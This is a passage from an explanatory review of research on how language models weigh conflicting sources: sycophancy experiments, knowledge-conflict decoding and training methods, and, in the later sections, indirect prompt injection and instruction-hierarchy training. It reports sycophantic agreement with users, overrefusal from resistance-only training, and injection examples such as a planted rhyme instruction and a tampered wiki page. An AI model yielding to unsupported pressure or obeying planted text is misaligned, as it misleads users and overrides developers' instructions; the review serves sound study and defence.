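These measures may make the models look worse than they are. The researchers measured each update in the units of the answer, so an update to a large economic figure counts as bigger than an update to a percentage, whichever outlet the prompt names. The paired comparison avoids that problem but counts a tie as half a success. The models kept their first answer in about half of all trials, and the resulting ties pull the result towards 50 per cent.

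Results are mixed on whether larger and newer models are better at using reliability, although Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that they are not. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had correlations of 0.06, significantly higher than their mini versions, but GPT-5 scored only 0.03. GPT-5 was the best at judging the claims themselves. It kept 92 per cent of its correct answers, and it changed its answer more when the outlet's number was closer to the truth than its own (correlation 0.22). A model can do this by checking a claim against what it already knows, without considering the outlet. This works least well on unfamiliar subjects, where outside information would be most useful. Models generally updated better on question sets where their first answers were more accurate.

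A model could ignore reliability because it misjudges the outlet or because it doesn't use its own judgement. To separate these, the researchers asked models to rate each outlet from 0 to 1 before answering again. The ratings correlated at 0.41 with the outlets' actual reliability scores, so the models knew something about the outlets, but not much. Their updates correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings and at 0.089 with the actual scores. Both failures therefore seem to contribute. The 0.46 may overstate how much the models used their ratings, because they gave them after seeing the claim, and an implausible number could have lowered both the rating and the update.

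The rating request was one of four prompts that the researchers compared with the plain question:

| Instruction before the second answer | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Think step by step | Better on two measures of judging a claim's truth |
| Rate the outlet's reliability, and update more for reliable outlets | Updates followed reliability more closely |
| Treat the first answer as a prior and the outlet's reliability as the strength of the evidence | Updates followed reliability more closely, but were too large, and models gave up more correct answers |
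| Say whether the first answer was correct, and keep it if so | Models kept more correct answers |

In the plain question, a user reports what an outlet said, and a model might reasonably discount all such hearsay. Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore told GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini that the models themselves had found the claim in a web search. Neither model's updates were detectably related to the outlet's reliability.

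### Why a stated track record has more effect

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested four newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option. When they attributed the sentence to a source described as right 20, 50 or 90 per cent of the time, the models chose the wrong option more often as the stated accuracy rose. The models also followed professors, textbooks and lookup tools far more often than a user who simply believed the answer. When a user and a credible source endorsed different wrong options, models that changed their answer chose the source's option more often than the user's.

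To judge a claim from a real outlet, a model has to recall what it knows about the outlet, estimate its accuracy and apply that estimate to the claim. Stating the accuracy in the prompt removes the first two steps. The invented sources fall in between, because a name such as "Civil Registry" shows what kind of source it is, and the model has no stored answer that conflicts with the claim. The difference between 20 and 90 per cent accuracy is also much larger than the difference between most newspapers, since even a poor newspaper can copy a statistic correctly.

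Shapira and colleagues tested newer models, but that probably doesn't fully explain the difference in results. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that a source's stated track record also influenced open-weight Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and that it mattered more than whether the source was a professor. A direct test would repeat Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment with each outlet's accuracy written beside its name. If the models then updated more on reliable outlets, their main difficulty would be judging which outlets are reliable.

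Even when models respond to a stated accuracy, they can give the claim too much weight. Suppose a question has four options, and a predictor is right with probability $p$ and otherwise picks a wrong option at random. Its prediction multiplies the odds of the option it names, against any other option, by

$$\frac{p}{(1-p)/3}.$$

At 90 per cent accuracy this is 27. At 25 per cent it is 1, so the prediction provides no information, and at 0 per cent it is 0, so the predicted option must be wrong. But *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found that Gemma and Qwen moved substantially towards the predicted option even at 25 and 0 per cent. The Gemma model tested by Kumaran and colleagues also gave too much weight to opposing advice from an adviser no better than chance.

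A stated track record is also easy to fake. In Shapira and colleagues' test, a user's report that a lookup tool had returned an answer swayed most models nearly as much as the tool itself. A web page could make a similar claim about itself, with or without hidden instructions. A model that learned a source's accuracy from its past predictions would be harder to exploit, but these experiments didn't test such learning. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) acknowledges that its experiments didn't either, since they varied only how the prompt described a source.

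### Does resisting users also mean resisting evidence?

Factual sycophancy means endorsing a false claim because the user appears to believe it. Researchers often attribute it to training on human approval, which can reward a model for agreeing. Shapira and colleagues argue that it is better understood as part of a general tendency to revise answers in response to the prompt, in which the model gives too much weight to an unsupported claim.

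To test whether models were trying to please the user, the researchers told them that either the user or only a private grader would see the answer. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. A separate task showed that the models understood who would see the answer and could use that information. This counts against the idea that models agree only when the user is watching. It doesn't rule out approval training as the original cause, because a model that learned to agree with users might do so no matter who reads the answer.

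The researchers next compared how often models adopted a user's suggested answer with how often they adopted a credible source's. The model had first answered half the questions wrongly, and for those the suggestion was correct. Opus 5 adopted 21 per cent of users' suggestions and 27 per cent of credible sources'. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78 and 98 per cent.

Sonnet 5 distinguished more than Opus 5 did between credible sources and users' unsupported beliefs. Its two figures differ by 20 points, while Opus 5's differ by only 6. But Sonnet 5 also gave too much weight to users' unsupported beliefs, so Opus 5 would look much better on a test of sycophancy alone.

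Confidence could explain part of the difference between the models. On a two-option question, a model that is 80 per cent sure of its answer should switch if a source that is right 90 per cent of the time disagrees, but a model that is 95 per cent sure should not. Opus 5 may have resisted both users and sources because it was more certain of its answers.

Changing one model's instructions avoids most of this problem. Shapira and colleagues used system prompts that told models not to agree too readily with the user, without mentioning other sources. They also tried steering vectors on the open-weight models. When these measures made a model follow users less, it usually followed credible sources less too. The two reductions correlated at 0.87 in the four newer models and 0.90 in two open-weight ones.

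Training can have the same side effect. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small open-weight models to keep correct answers when a user disagreed without giving evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 8B then gave way 33 points less often, but it also corrected wrong first answers 54 points less often when the prompt supplied a passage with the evidence. The training reduced unsupported changes in three of the four models, and in each of those it impaired useful correction on three of four datasets. When Llama 3.1 was trained both to resist unsupported disagreement and to accept useful correction, it improved on both for three of the four datasets, so improving one doesn't always impair the other.

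*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) found that models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27 to 47 per cent of correct suggestions from an unsure user.

### Removing a thousand weights

Two behaviours can be correlated without depending on the same parts of a model. Shapira and colleagues therefore looked for weights that support sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and tested the effects of removing them.

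They collected 512 examples in which each model had abandoned a correct answer because of a user's unsupported suggestion or doubt. For each weight $w$, they estimated how much less likely the sycophantic answers would become if the weight were zero:

$$\text{score}(w) = -w\,\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial w}.$$

The loss here is lower when the model gives the sycophantic answer more probability. If $w$ is 0.02 and the slope is −5, setting $w$ to zero should raise the loss by about 0.1. The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, about one in ten million of the eligible weights. None of the examples used to choose these weights contained a claim from an outside source.

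After the weights were removed, Llama gave way 37.5 per cent of the time on new questions with the same kinds of user influence, down from 57.4 per cent, and Qwen 29.4 per cent, down from 51.3 per cent. But reliable sources also lost influence, even when they were right. The table shows how much a suggestion changed the log odds of the suggested answer before and after the removal.

| Suggestion | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
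|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, from a user | 5.6 | 3.6 | 16.4 | 9.4 |
| Wrong, from a reliable source | 6.5 | 3.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Correct, from a user | 5.9 | 3.0 | 19.1 | 13.3 |
| Correct, from a reliable source | 6.1 | 2.9 | 24.9 | 18.7 |

In Llama, a reliable source's correct suggestion lost 53 per cent of its effect, while a user's wrong suggestion lost only 35 per cent. Qwen showed the better pattern, with the reliable source's correct suggestion losing 25 per cent and the user's wrong one losing 42 per cent.

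General damage is an unlikely explanation. Removing 1,000 other weights of similar size from the same matrices barely changed how often either model gave way. The targeted removal changed most scores on tests of knowledge, reading and coding by no more than a few points. The models could still learn made-up category labels from examples in the prompt, so they had not lost the general ability to use new information.

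The researchers then chose another 1,000 weights using only claims from reliable sources. Of these, 39 per cent in Llama and 30 per cent in Qwen were also in the sycophancy set. Two random sets of 1,000 would almost never share any weights, and a set chosen for factual recall shared about 1 per cent. But the overlap was much lower than when the researchers repeated the sycophancy selection with different examples, which recovered 85 per cent of the same weights in Llama and 70 per cent in Qwen.

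The shared weights might help a model copy whichever option the prompt names, but copying can't explain all the results. Llama's results partly fit the copying explanation. When a reliable source cast doubt on a wrong answer without naming another, removing the weights reduced the source's effect by only 15 per cent, compared with 53 per cent when the source named the correct option. In Qwen, however, removing the weights reduced the effect of doubts by 34 per cent, more than it reduced the effect of correct suggestions.

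The results also apply only to factual sycophancy. Removing the weights didn't consistently reduce overly positive feedback on users' work or excessive validation of their personal judgements.

### Could short answers create the link?

Shapira and colleagues' behavioural prompts all asked for only the letter of an option. Lee (2026) suggests in *Room to Reconsider* that such restrictions can make sycophancy and self-correction look more closely linked than they are. Lee asked four small open-weight models multiple-choice questions, then had the user reply, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B could write at most 96 tokens before its final answer, it abandoned 8 per cent of its correct answers and corrected 12 per cent of its wrong ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 14 per cent and corrected 43 per cent.

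Lee also trained a classifier on the internal activity of three of the models to predict which wrong answers they would correct, then tested whether it could predict which right answers they would abandon. It improved on predictions from the model's confidence alone in all three when replies were short, but not when they were long. This suggests that when a model has to reply briefly, one general tendency to change its answer drives both behaviours, and that reasoning helps to separate them.

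That may not apply to Shapira and colleagues' results. Lee's largest model had 8 billion parameters, and the user's challenge contained no evidence. Repeating the comparison between users and credible sources while letting the newer models reason would show whether they also become more selective.

### What a sycophancy score misses

A test that counts only abandoned correct answers gives a perfect score to a model that never changes its answers. When Lee made OLMo 2 7B begin its reply with "The answer is (", it abandoned none of its correct answers but corrected none of its wrong ones. When it could write a full reply, it abandoned 20 per cent of its correct answers and corrected 34 per cent of its wrong ones.

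Lee gives a formula for the overall effect of a challenge on accuracy:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,c - a\,k,$$

where $a$ is the model's accuracy before the challenge, $c$ is the share of wrong answers it corrects and $k$ is the share of right answers it abandons. Qwen3-4B started at 66 per cent. With long replies it gained 14.7 points from corrections and lost 9 from abandoned answers, so its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The balance depends on how often the model was right to begin with. At the same rates, a model that started at 90 per cent would lose about 8 points.

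Tests of sycophancy should therefore include justified corrections as well as unsupported pressure, and should report results for true and false suggestions separately. Half the suggestions from credible sources were true and half were false, and Opus 5 accepted 27 per cent of them overall. It may have accepted 54 per cent of the true suggestions and none of the false ones, which would show good judgement, or 27 per cent of each, which would show only that it was hard to persuade.

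## Which methods improve the balance, and what do they cost?

A test of any method for improving the balance must measure both how often the model accepts a text that corrects it and how often it accepts one that misleads it. The same is true of tests of sycophancy.

### Why both rates matter

Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A accepts 95 per cent of true corrections and 60 per cent of false ones, while model B accepts 40 per cent and 10 per cent. If a share $f$ of the texts that contradict a model are false, the error rates are

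$$\begin{aligned} \text{errors}_A &= 0.05(1-f) + 0.60f, \\ \text{errors}_B &= 0.60(1-f) + 0.10f. \end{aligned}$$

B makes fewer errors only when $f$ is above $0.55/1.05$, or about 52 per cent. So A is better for reading a carefully maintained database, and B for reading posts that are mostly wrong. A test with only false texts would favour B for both uses.

Which method is better also depends on how much harm each error does. If believing a falsehood does ten times as much harm as missing a correction, B becomes better once about 10 per cent of the texts are false.

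Real methods have a break-even point too. If a method prevents errors on a share $g$ of false texts but adds errors on a share $l$ of true ones, it reduces total errors only when the proportion of texts that are false, $f$, exceeds $l/(l+g)$. Several of the methods below resemble theories of how the brain chooses between stored habits and new evidence, although the papers don't present them that way.

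### Keeping the more confident answer

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested one of the simplest rules. The model answers each question once without a document and once with it, and the rule keeps the answer with the higher average token probability. They collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, each with a document containing the answer, and then altered the answer in the document by varying amounts.

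Answers written with a document tend to get high probabilities, which gives them an advantage, so a calibrated version of the rule compares percentiles. In another example with invented numbers, the stored answer has a probability of 0.80, higher than 85 per cent of the model's answers without documents. The document's answer has a probability of 0.95, higher than only 40 per cent of its answers with documents. The first rule selects the document's answer, while the calibrated rule selects the stored one.

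The table shows the results for GPT-4o, in per cent.

| Rule | Follows a false document | Keeps a wrong stored answer | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 4 | 61.5 |
| Higher probability | 39 | 9 | 69.3 |
| Higher percentile | 21 | 17 | 75.4 |

(The paper's own table gives half the figures in the first two columns, apparently because it counts them as shares of all conflicts, and half the conflicts were of each kind.)

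The calibrated rule is more accurate than switching to stored answers at random, which reached only 57.5 per cent accuracy when it kept as many wrong answers as the rule did. The rule's benefit therefore doesn't come only from favouring stored answers. But it also makes the model keep four times as many wrong answers as it would without the rule. At these rates, the rule reduces errors only if more than about a quarter of the conflicting documents are false, and half of them were false in the test.

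This is close to Daw, Niv and Dayan's theory, in which the less uncertain system takes control. But uncertainty in their theory reflects how much a system has learned, while a language model can give a high token probability to a wrong answer.

### Contrasting the answers with and without the text

Context-aware decoding came from the opposite concern, that models ignore their prompts. It runs the model with and without the text at every token and amplifies the difference. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, show that this method and several successors all follow one formula. For the log odds $\ell$ between two possible tokens, it is

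$$\ell = (1-\tau)\,\ell_{\text{without text}} + \tau\,\ell_{\text{with text}}.$$

This is the same kind of weighted average as for habit and planning, except that the weight $\tau$ can be greater than 1. When $\tau$ is 0, the text has no effect, and when it is 1, the model gives its ordinary answer. At the tested strength, context-aware decoding uses a $\tau$ of 2.

Suppose one document falsely makes Lyon the capital of France, and another correctly reports that Spain won the World Cup. With invented log odds for the right answer, the results are:

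| Right answer | Without text | With text | $\tau = 0.5$ | $\tau = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | +2 | −1 | +0.5 | −4 |
| Spain | −2 | +1 | −0.5 | +4 |

A positive number means the model answers correctly. Halving the weight corrects the Paris answer but makes the Spain answer wrong, and doubling it increases the model's confidence in Lyon. No fixed weight gets both answers right. Amplification corrects an answer only when the model would otherwise give its wrong stored answer even after reading a true text.

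Later versions adapt the contrast. AdaCAD increases it when the two sets of probabilities differ more. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024) treats conflicting tokens differently from the rest. *CoCoA* (2025) argues that a fixed contrast over-corrects when the text and the model already agree. But Jiang and colleagues object that these methods still rest on the assumption that the text should override the model's stored knowledge.

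Their own method, Adaptive Regime Routing, can set $\tau$ above or below 1. It checks whether the model's top choice has a higher probability with the text or without it. If the probability is higher with the text, $\tau$ becomes $1+s$, and otherwise it becomes $1-s$, where $s$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ.

To test it, they found facts that each model got either right or wrong in all three phrasings of a question. They gave the model a true text if it had been wrong and a false one if it had been right. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers.

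| Method | Llama 3 8B, true text | Llama 3 8B, false text | Qwen2.5 7B, true text | Qwen2.5 7B, false text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output | 59.5 | 4.5 | 89.5 | 1.0 |
| Context-aware decoding | 21.8 | 0.8 | 25.8 | 0.3 |
| AdaCAD | 51.5 | 3.3 | 81.3 | 0.8 |
| Adaptive Regime Routing | 75.0 | 33.3 | 85.8 | 15.8 |

Context-aware decoding did badly even with true texts, partly because it damaged the wording of the answers. Strong amplification made Qwen shorten "Greenland shark" to "Greenland" and made Llama keep copying after it had given the answer.

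The new method did better, but both models still failed on most false texts. Some of the improvement comes from relying on the text a little less. With a fixed $\tau$ of 0.75, Llama scored 71 per cent with true texts and 18 per cent with false ones. The method can also lower accuracy when documents are reliable. On a standard set of questions with correct passages, Qwen's score fell from 60.4 to 48.4 per cent. The method also needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

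*SPARK* (2026) adjusts the balance inside the model, as steering vectors do. It uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to set how much each feed-forward layer contributes. The settings it learns depend on the conflicts constructed for its training.

### Answering twice and then comparing

A model can also compare the two answers in words. *Astute RAG* (2024) does this for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search supplies documents for the model to read. As *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) describes the procedure, the model first writes passages from memory, without seeing the documents. It then labels every passage with its source, groups those that agree and discards unreliable ones. Finally, it answers the question from each group and picks the most reliable answer.

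The developers found that this method beat others whether retrieval was good or poor. It didn't help in a later test on Qwen2.5 7B, reported in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025). When the model was given false documents, its accuracy was between 7 and 13 per cent on three sets of questions, about a percentage point lower than with an ordinary prompt.

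Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, got better results from larger models. They use the term "situated faithfulness" for answering correctly whether the text is right or wrong. In their main method, the model answers from memory, answers from the text, and then reasons about which answer to trust. They compared this with ClashEval's uncalibrated rule and with a threshold rule, which keeps the stored answer if the model is confident enough in it. The table shows GPT-4o mini's accuracy on trivia and on FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time.

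| Method | Trivia, true text | Trivia, false text | FreshQA, true text | FreshQA, false text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 96.0 | 12.3 | 96.3 | 2.3 |
| Higher probability | 94.7 | 39.7 | 88.7 | 22.7 |
| Threshold on stored answer | 89.6 | 77.0 | 83.6 | 38.3 |
| Reasoned comparison | 92.3 | 71.3 | 82.7 | 47.0 |

Reasoning about the two answers is worthwhile on trivia once about 6 per cent of the texts are false. On FreshQA the threshold is about 23 per cent, because the model knows fewer of the answers and loses more by doubting a true text. The best method therefore depends on the questions as well as the documents.

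The gain from reasoning also depends on the model. For Llama 3 8B, reasoning raised the average score over six sets of questions only from 51.0 to 53.5, while the threshold rule reached 58.7. In one case, the model correctly gave Richard Daley's years as mayor of Chicago, then wrote that it had no information about other cities and accepted a document that described him as mayor of Philadelphia. Huang and colleagues then had the model write arguments for both the right and the wrong choice, and trained it to prefer the arguments for the right one. This raised the average to 62.4.

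Sun and colleagues found that asking models to explain their answers made them rely more on the prompt. This helped when the task was about the passage and hurt when it required stored knowledge. Huang and colleagues may have avoided some of this effect by having the model write down its stored answer separately.

Like deliberate planning, the method takes extra time and computation. By Kool and colleagues' cost-benefit account, it would make sense to use it only for questions where the expected gain in accuracy justifies the effort.

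### Training on good and bad persuasion

Training can improve the balance without adding extra steps to every answer. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn. A reply scored one point if its answer was correct, plus one for every correct answer in the branches that followed it. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using equal numbers of cases where the model should resist persuasion and cases where it should accept it.

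For comparison, they trained other copies on only one kind of case. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 70B ended up with the right answer.

| Training | Started right, heard a wrong answer | Started wrong, heard the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| Only accepting | 41.7 | 66.2 |
| Only resisting | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| Both | 80.4 | 68.7 |

Training the model only to resist nearly destroyed its ability to accept corrections. It didn't improve resistance on this test, and in some training runs the model learned to refuse to answer at all. Balanced training improved both resistance and the acceptance of corrections in this model and in Llama 3.1 8B. In the older Mistral 7B, resistance rose from 25.3 to 53.0 per cent, but accepted corrections fell from 65.6 to 59.2 per cent.

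Asking "Are you sure?" without offering new evidence cut the untrained 70B model's accuracy from 73 to 40 per cent, but the balanced model's accuracy stayed at 73 per cent.

In the 8B version, the probabilities of the two competing answers were enough to predict with 96 per cent accuracy whether the model would switch. How confident each speaker sounded made no significant difference. Training therefore seems to have built something like ClashEval's rule into the weights. This protects the model from being swayed by a confident tone, but it can assign a true and surprising correction as low a probability as a lie.

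### Rewarding the better source

*Resisting Contextual Interference* uses reinforcement learning to teach a similar choice. Ordinary reinforcement learning with documents can fail to teach it, because a model that nearly always follows the document rarely tries its stored answer and so rarely earns a reward for it.

The new method, called Knowledgeable-R1, trains three behaviours together: answering without the document, answering with it, and giving the no-document answer even when the document is present. For the last of these, the model doesn't write a new answer. Training takes one it wrote without the document and adjusts how likely the model is to give it with the document in the prompt. The adjustment depends on the answer's advantage, which compares its reward $R$ with the rewards of all the answers to the same prompt:

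$$\text{advantage} = \frac{R - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

Suppose a document is false and the model samples eight responses to a prompt containing it. Four follow the document and get a reward of 0, while four give the model's stored answer and get a reward of 1. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the responses with the stored answer have an advantage of +1 and the others have −1. Training then makes the stored answer more likely the next time the model sees this prompt.

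When the document is right and the stored answer is wrong, the method favours the document's answer and penalizes the stored one. But it can shrink that penalty to as little as a hundredth of its full size, and in the main experiment it did so within eight training steps. This keeps the stored answer available as a fallback, but it also biases the training towards memory.

In one set of tests on Qwen2.5 7B, the method was 79.6 per cent accurate when only the stored answer was right, compared with 46.5 per cent for ordinary reinforcement learning. When only the document was right, it was 69.1 per cent accurate, compared with 72.2. The method is therefore more accurate overall if the document is false in more than about 9 per cent of such conflicts. It still did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on false documents when only 1 per cent of the training documents were false.

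The closest parallel in the brain literature is the mixture of experts, but here the same weights produce both the answer from stored habits and the answer from new evidence, with no separate gating network to choose between them.

### Learning from an ideal observer's guesses

All of this training rewards answers that turn out to be true. A different approach, Bayesian teaching, trains a model to imitate an ideal observer, including its mistakes. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies models that Qiu and colleagues trained this way on a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. The user's preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time stay the same, so the model can infer them from the user's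 choices.

The ideal observer assigns a probability to every possible set of preferences $\theta$, updates these by Bayes' rule after each choice, and recommends the flight with the highest expected value:

$$\text{value(flight)} = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,(\theta \cdot \text{flight}).$$

Here $\theta \cdot \text{flight}$ multiplies each feature of the flight by the user's preference for it and adds up the results.

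One copy of Gemma 2 9B learned from the ideal observer's recommendations and another from the flights users really wanted. On new cases, the first agreed with the ideal observer 84 per cent of the time and the second 69 per cent. Without either kind of training, the model was close to the chance rate of 33 per cent.

The ideal observer's guesses make better training data than the true answers because they depend only on the evidence so far. In the first round nobody can know what the user wants, so the true answer partly reflects information the model doesn't have. Training on the observer's guesses teaches the model to make updates that the evidence warrants, even though some are wrong, instead of rewarding lucky ones.

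The model trained on guesses also made more sensible mistakes. When it was wrong, it gave the ideal observer's second choice an average probability of 52 per cent and the last choice 17 per cent. The other copy gave them 48 and 26 per cent. Changing the order of the evidence did not significantly affect either.

This method is the closest to the ideal learner that Behrens and colleagues compared with people. But the flight task tests only part of arbitration, because the model has no stored answer about a new user's preferences and the user has no reason to mislead it.

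### Telling a current model what to trust

Most of these tests used GPT-4o or open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which are well behind today's best. On newer models, a simple instruction to use stored knowledge can have a very large effect, as it did in Jeripity Venkata's test. The models' answers under this instruction also depended on how strongly they had stored the fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence on 12 per cent of the most obscure facts and none of the best-known ones.

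Every document in the test was false, so the result may not reflect good arbitration. We can't tell how many true corrections the same instruction would make these models reject. Jeripity Venkata suggests telling models to check unverified sources against their own knowledge, and notes that nobody has tested how well this works against an attacker.

### Miscalibrated confidence and forged reliability

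Confidence rules work only if a model is less confident when it is wrong. If it gave every stored answer a probability of 0.9, right or wrong, a threshold would keep all of them or none. Converting probabilities to percentiles doesn't reliably fix this. When Huang and colleagues applied the percentile version to Llama 3 8B, its average score rose from 53.5 to 56.0, but on ClashEval's questions it fell from 47.1 to 39.4.

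An attacker can also influence some of these measures. ClashEval's rule and Adaptive Regime Routing both use the model's confidence after it has read the text, so a fluent, assertive falsehood can raise the score meant to detect it. The threshold rule uses only the model's confidence in its stored answer, which the text can't change. This may be why it did much better on false trivia texts, with 77.0 per cent correct against 39.7. But when confidence in the stored answer is low, the threshold rule accepts the text's answer even if it is false.

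Checking whether a claim is plausible mainly catches careless lies, because an attacker would choose a false value close to the true one. In ClashEval, the correct maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation was 30 milligrams. GPT-4o rejected a document that gave the dose as 300 milligrams but accepted one that gave it as 45.

In the worst case, false texts copy every sign of reliability, and the model accepts true and false ones at the same rate $a$. Its error rate is then

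$$(1-a)(1-f) + af.$$

The model does best by accepting every text if fewer than half are false, and none if more than half are. No threshold in between improves on this. To do better, the model needs evidence that the attacker can't write into the text, such as a separate record of how often the source has been right. Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty's model of the brain includes such a record for habit and planning, but none of the methods above includes one for the sources a language model reads.

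## How can a model learn from a text without obeying it?

Even if a model knew exactly how often a source had been right, it still wouldn't know whether to follow the source's instructions. Suppose a user asks for a two-sentence summary of an encyclopedia article about Warsaw. The encyclopedia is right 99 per cent of the time, so the model has good reason to believe its figure for the city's population. But someone has added a line telling anyone who summarises the article to write in rhyme. The model should ignore that line, because the user didn't ask for a poem and the encyclopedia's accuracy has no bearing on how the user wants the summary written.

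Giving more weight to reliable sources won't stop a model from obeying an instruction in an article. A source's reliability affects how far its claims should move a belief, but "write in rhyme" is not a claim that could be true or false. If a model gives everything in an encyclopedia article a weight of 0.99 because the encyclopedia is accurate, it will be more likely to write in rhyme than if the encyclopedia were less accurate.

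The model needs to judge the article's credibility (how good it is as evidence) separately from its authority (its right to direct the model). The user in this example could be wrong about the population of Warsaw and still be entitled to ask for a poem.

The line about rhyme is a prompt injection. An injection is direct when users write it themselves, for example to override a developer's rules, and indirect when it arrives in a web page, email or file that the model reads. Most defences focus on planted instructions.

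### Ranking who may give instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models were vulnerable because they often gave text from strangers the same priority as text from the developer. Their hierarchy ranks the developer's system message first, the user's messages second, and the output of tools such as web search last. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the higher-ranked ones. Otherwise it should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it cannot continue.

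"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes training GPT-3.5 Turbo to handle instructions of different ranks, both when they are compatible and when they conflict. For compatible instructions, the researchers split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, gave the parts different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. In the paper's main example, a user asks whether the Philadelphia 76ers won. One search result contains an unrelated command and another gives the score, 121–105. The model should report the score and ignore the command.

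The training made the model more resistant to attacks, even kinds that were missing from its training data. But the model also did worse on two tests of harmless requests that the researchers had designed to be easy to mistake for attacks. Wallace and colleagues trained the model to ignore every instruction it found in web pages.

That rule is too strict for many tasks. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives tool outputs and quoted text no authority by default, but lets users and developers delegate some authority to them. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature usually wants it to follow the project's README file. A developer can also tell the model to use a customer's written preferences only for style. If those preferences ask for a closing thank-you and free shipping, the model should include the thank-you but refuse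 the free shipping.

Credibility matters again when a user delegates authority to a text. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the model to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but an attacker has altered the page so that some of the instructions would weaken the security of the company's accounts. The user meant the model to follow the IT department's instructions, not an attacker's, so the model has to judge from evidence who wrote them. OpenAI wants the model to notice that the altered instructions contradict normal practice and ask the user before doing anything.

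### Which instructions survive a conflict?

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, turn the ranking into a formula. The model starts with $B_0$, the set of all possible responses, and goes through the roles from highest to lowest. If $C_i$ is the set of responses that role $i$ would accept, then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if the two sets overlap} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

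Suppose the developer requires English, the user wants two sentences, and an article the model is reading contains an instruction to write in Polish. No response in Polish can meet the developer's requirement, so the model drops the article's instruction. The formula doesn't remove the article's population figure, because the figure is not an instruction.

Under the formula, the model could still write the poem. A two-sentence summary in English can rhyme, so the article's instruction doesn't conflict with the others, and the model will follow it unless it takes the user's request to imply ordinary prose. Ranking tool output last settles conflicts, but it doesn't establish that the model should follow instructions in tool output at all. The *Model Spec* avoids this problem by giving tool output no authority until someone delegates it.

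### Training a model to resist without refusing everything

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini by reinforcement learning on simple tasks that a short program could grade, while a second model kept writing new conflicting messages. A model can learn to resist attacks by refusing anything that resembles one, so some tasks included a harmless request that looks forbidden, such as a request for a password that the developer has said is not confidential. The model failed these tasks if it refused.

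They also trained a version without the harmless tasks. All the scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Training tasks | Resists conflicting instructions | Accepts harmless requests | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.773 |
| Without the harmless tasks | 0.957 | 0.831 | 0.613 |

Leaving out the harmless tasks gained 1.6 points of resistance but lost 11.9 points on harmless requests. By the break-even formula in the previous section, that would reduce total errors only if more than about 88 per cent of requests were attacks. (This is a rough figure, because the two scores come from different sets of tests.)

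The full training caused smaller declines, which OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists under the heading "No capability regressions". The model's responses beat those of an older OpenAI model, o1, 66 per cent of the time, down from 71 per cent, and a score for how well users would like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, with a bonus for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2 per cent of tasks against the original model and 11.7 per cent against the trained one, or 7.1 per cent when a second copy of the trained model checked each response. An automated attacker that trained against the new model gradually improved, so a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks can overstate how secure a model is.

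Other researchers have extended the hierarchy. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks and penalises serious violations more heavily. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) argues that existing training sets lack cases where two whole goals conflict, and that current models handle them poorly. *RAISED* (2026) trains agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) to behave as if a planted instruction were absent. It notes that an agent can't discard everything a tool returns, because the same output may contain useful guidance.

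Training on more attacks can leave agents easier to hijack, according to research described in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026). A large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

### Marking text as data

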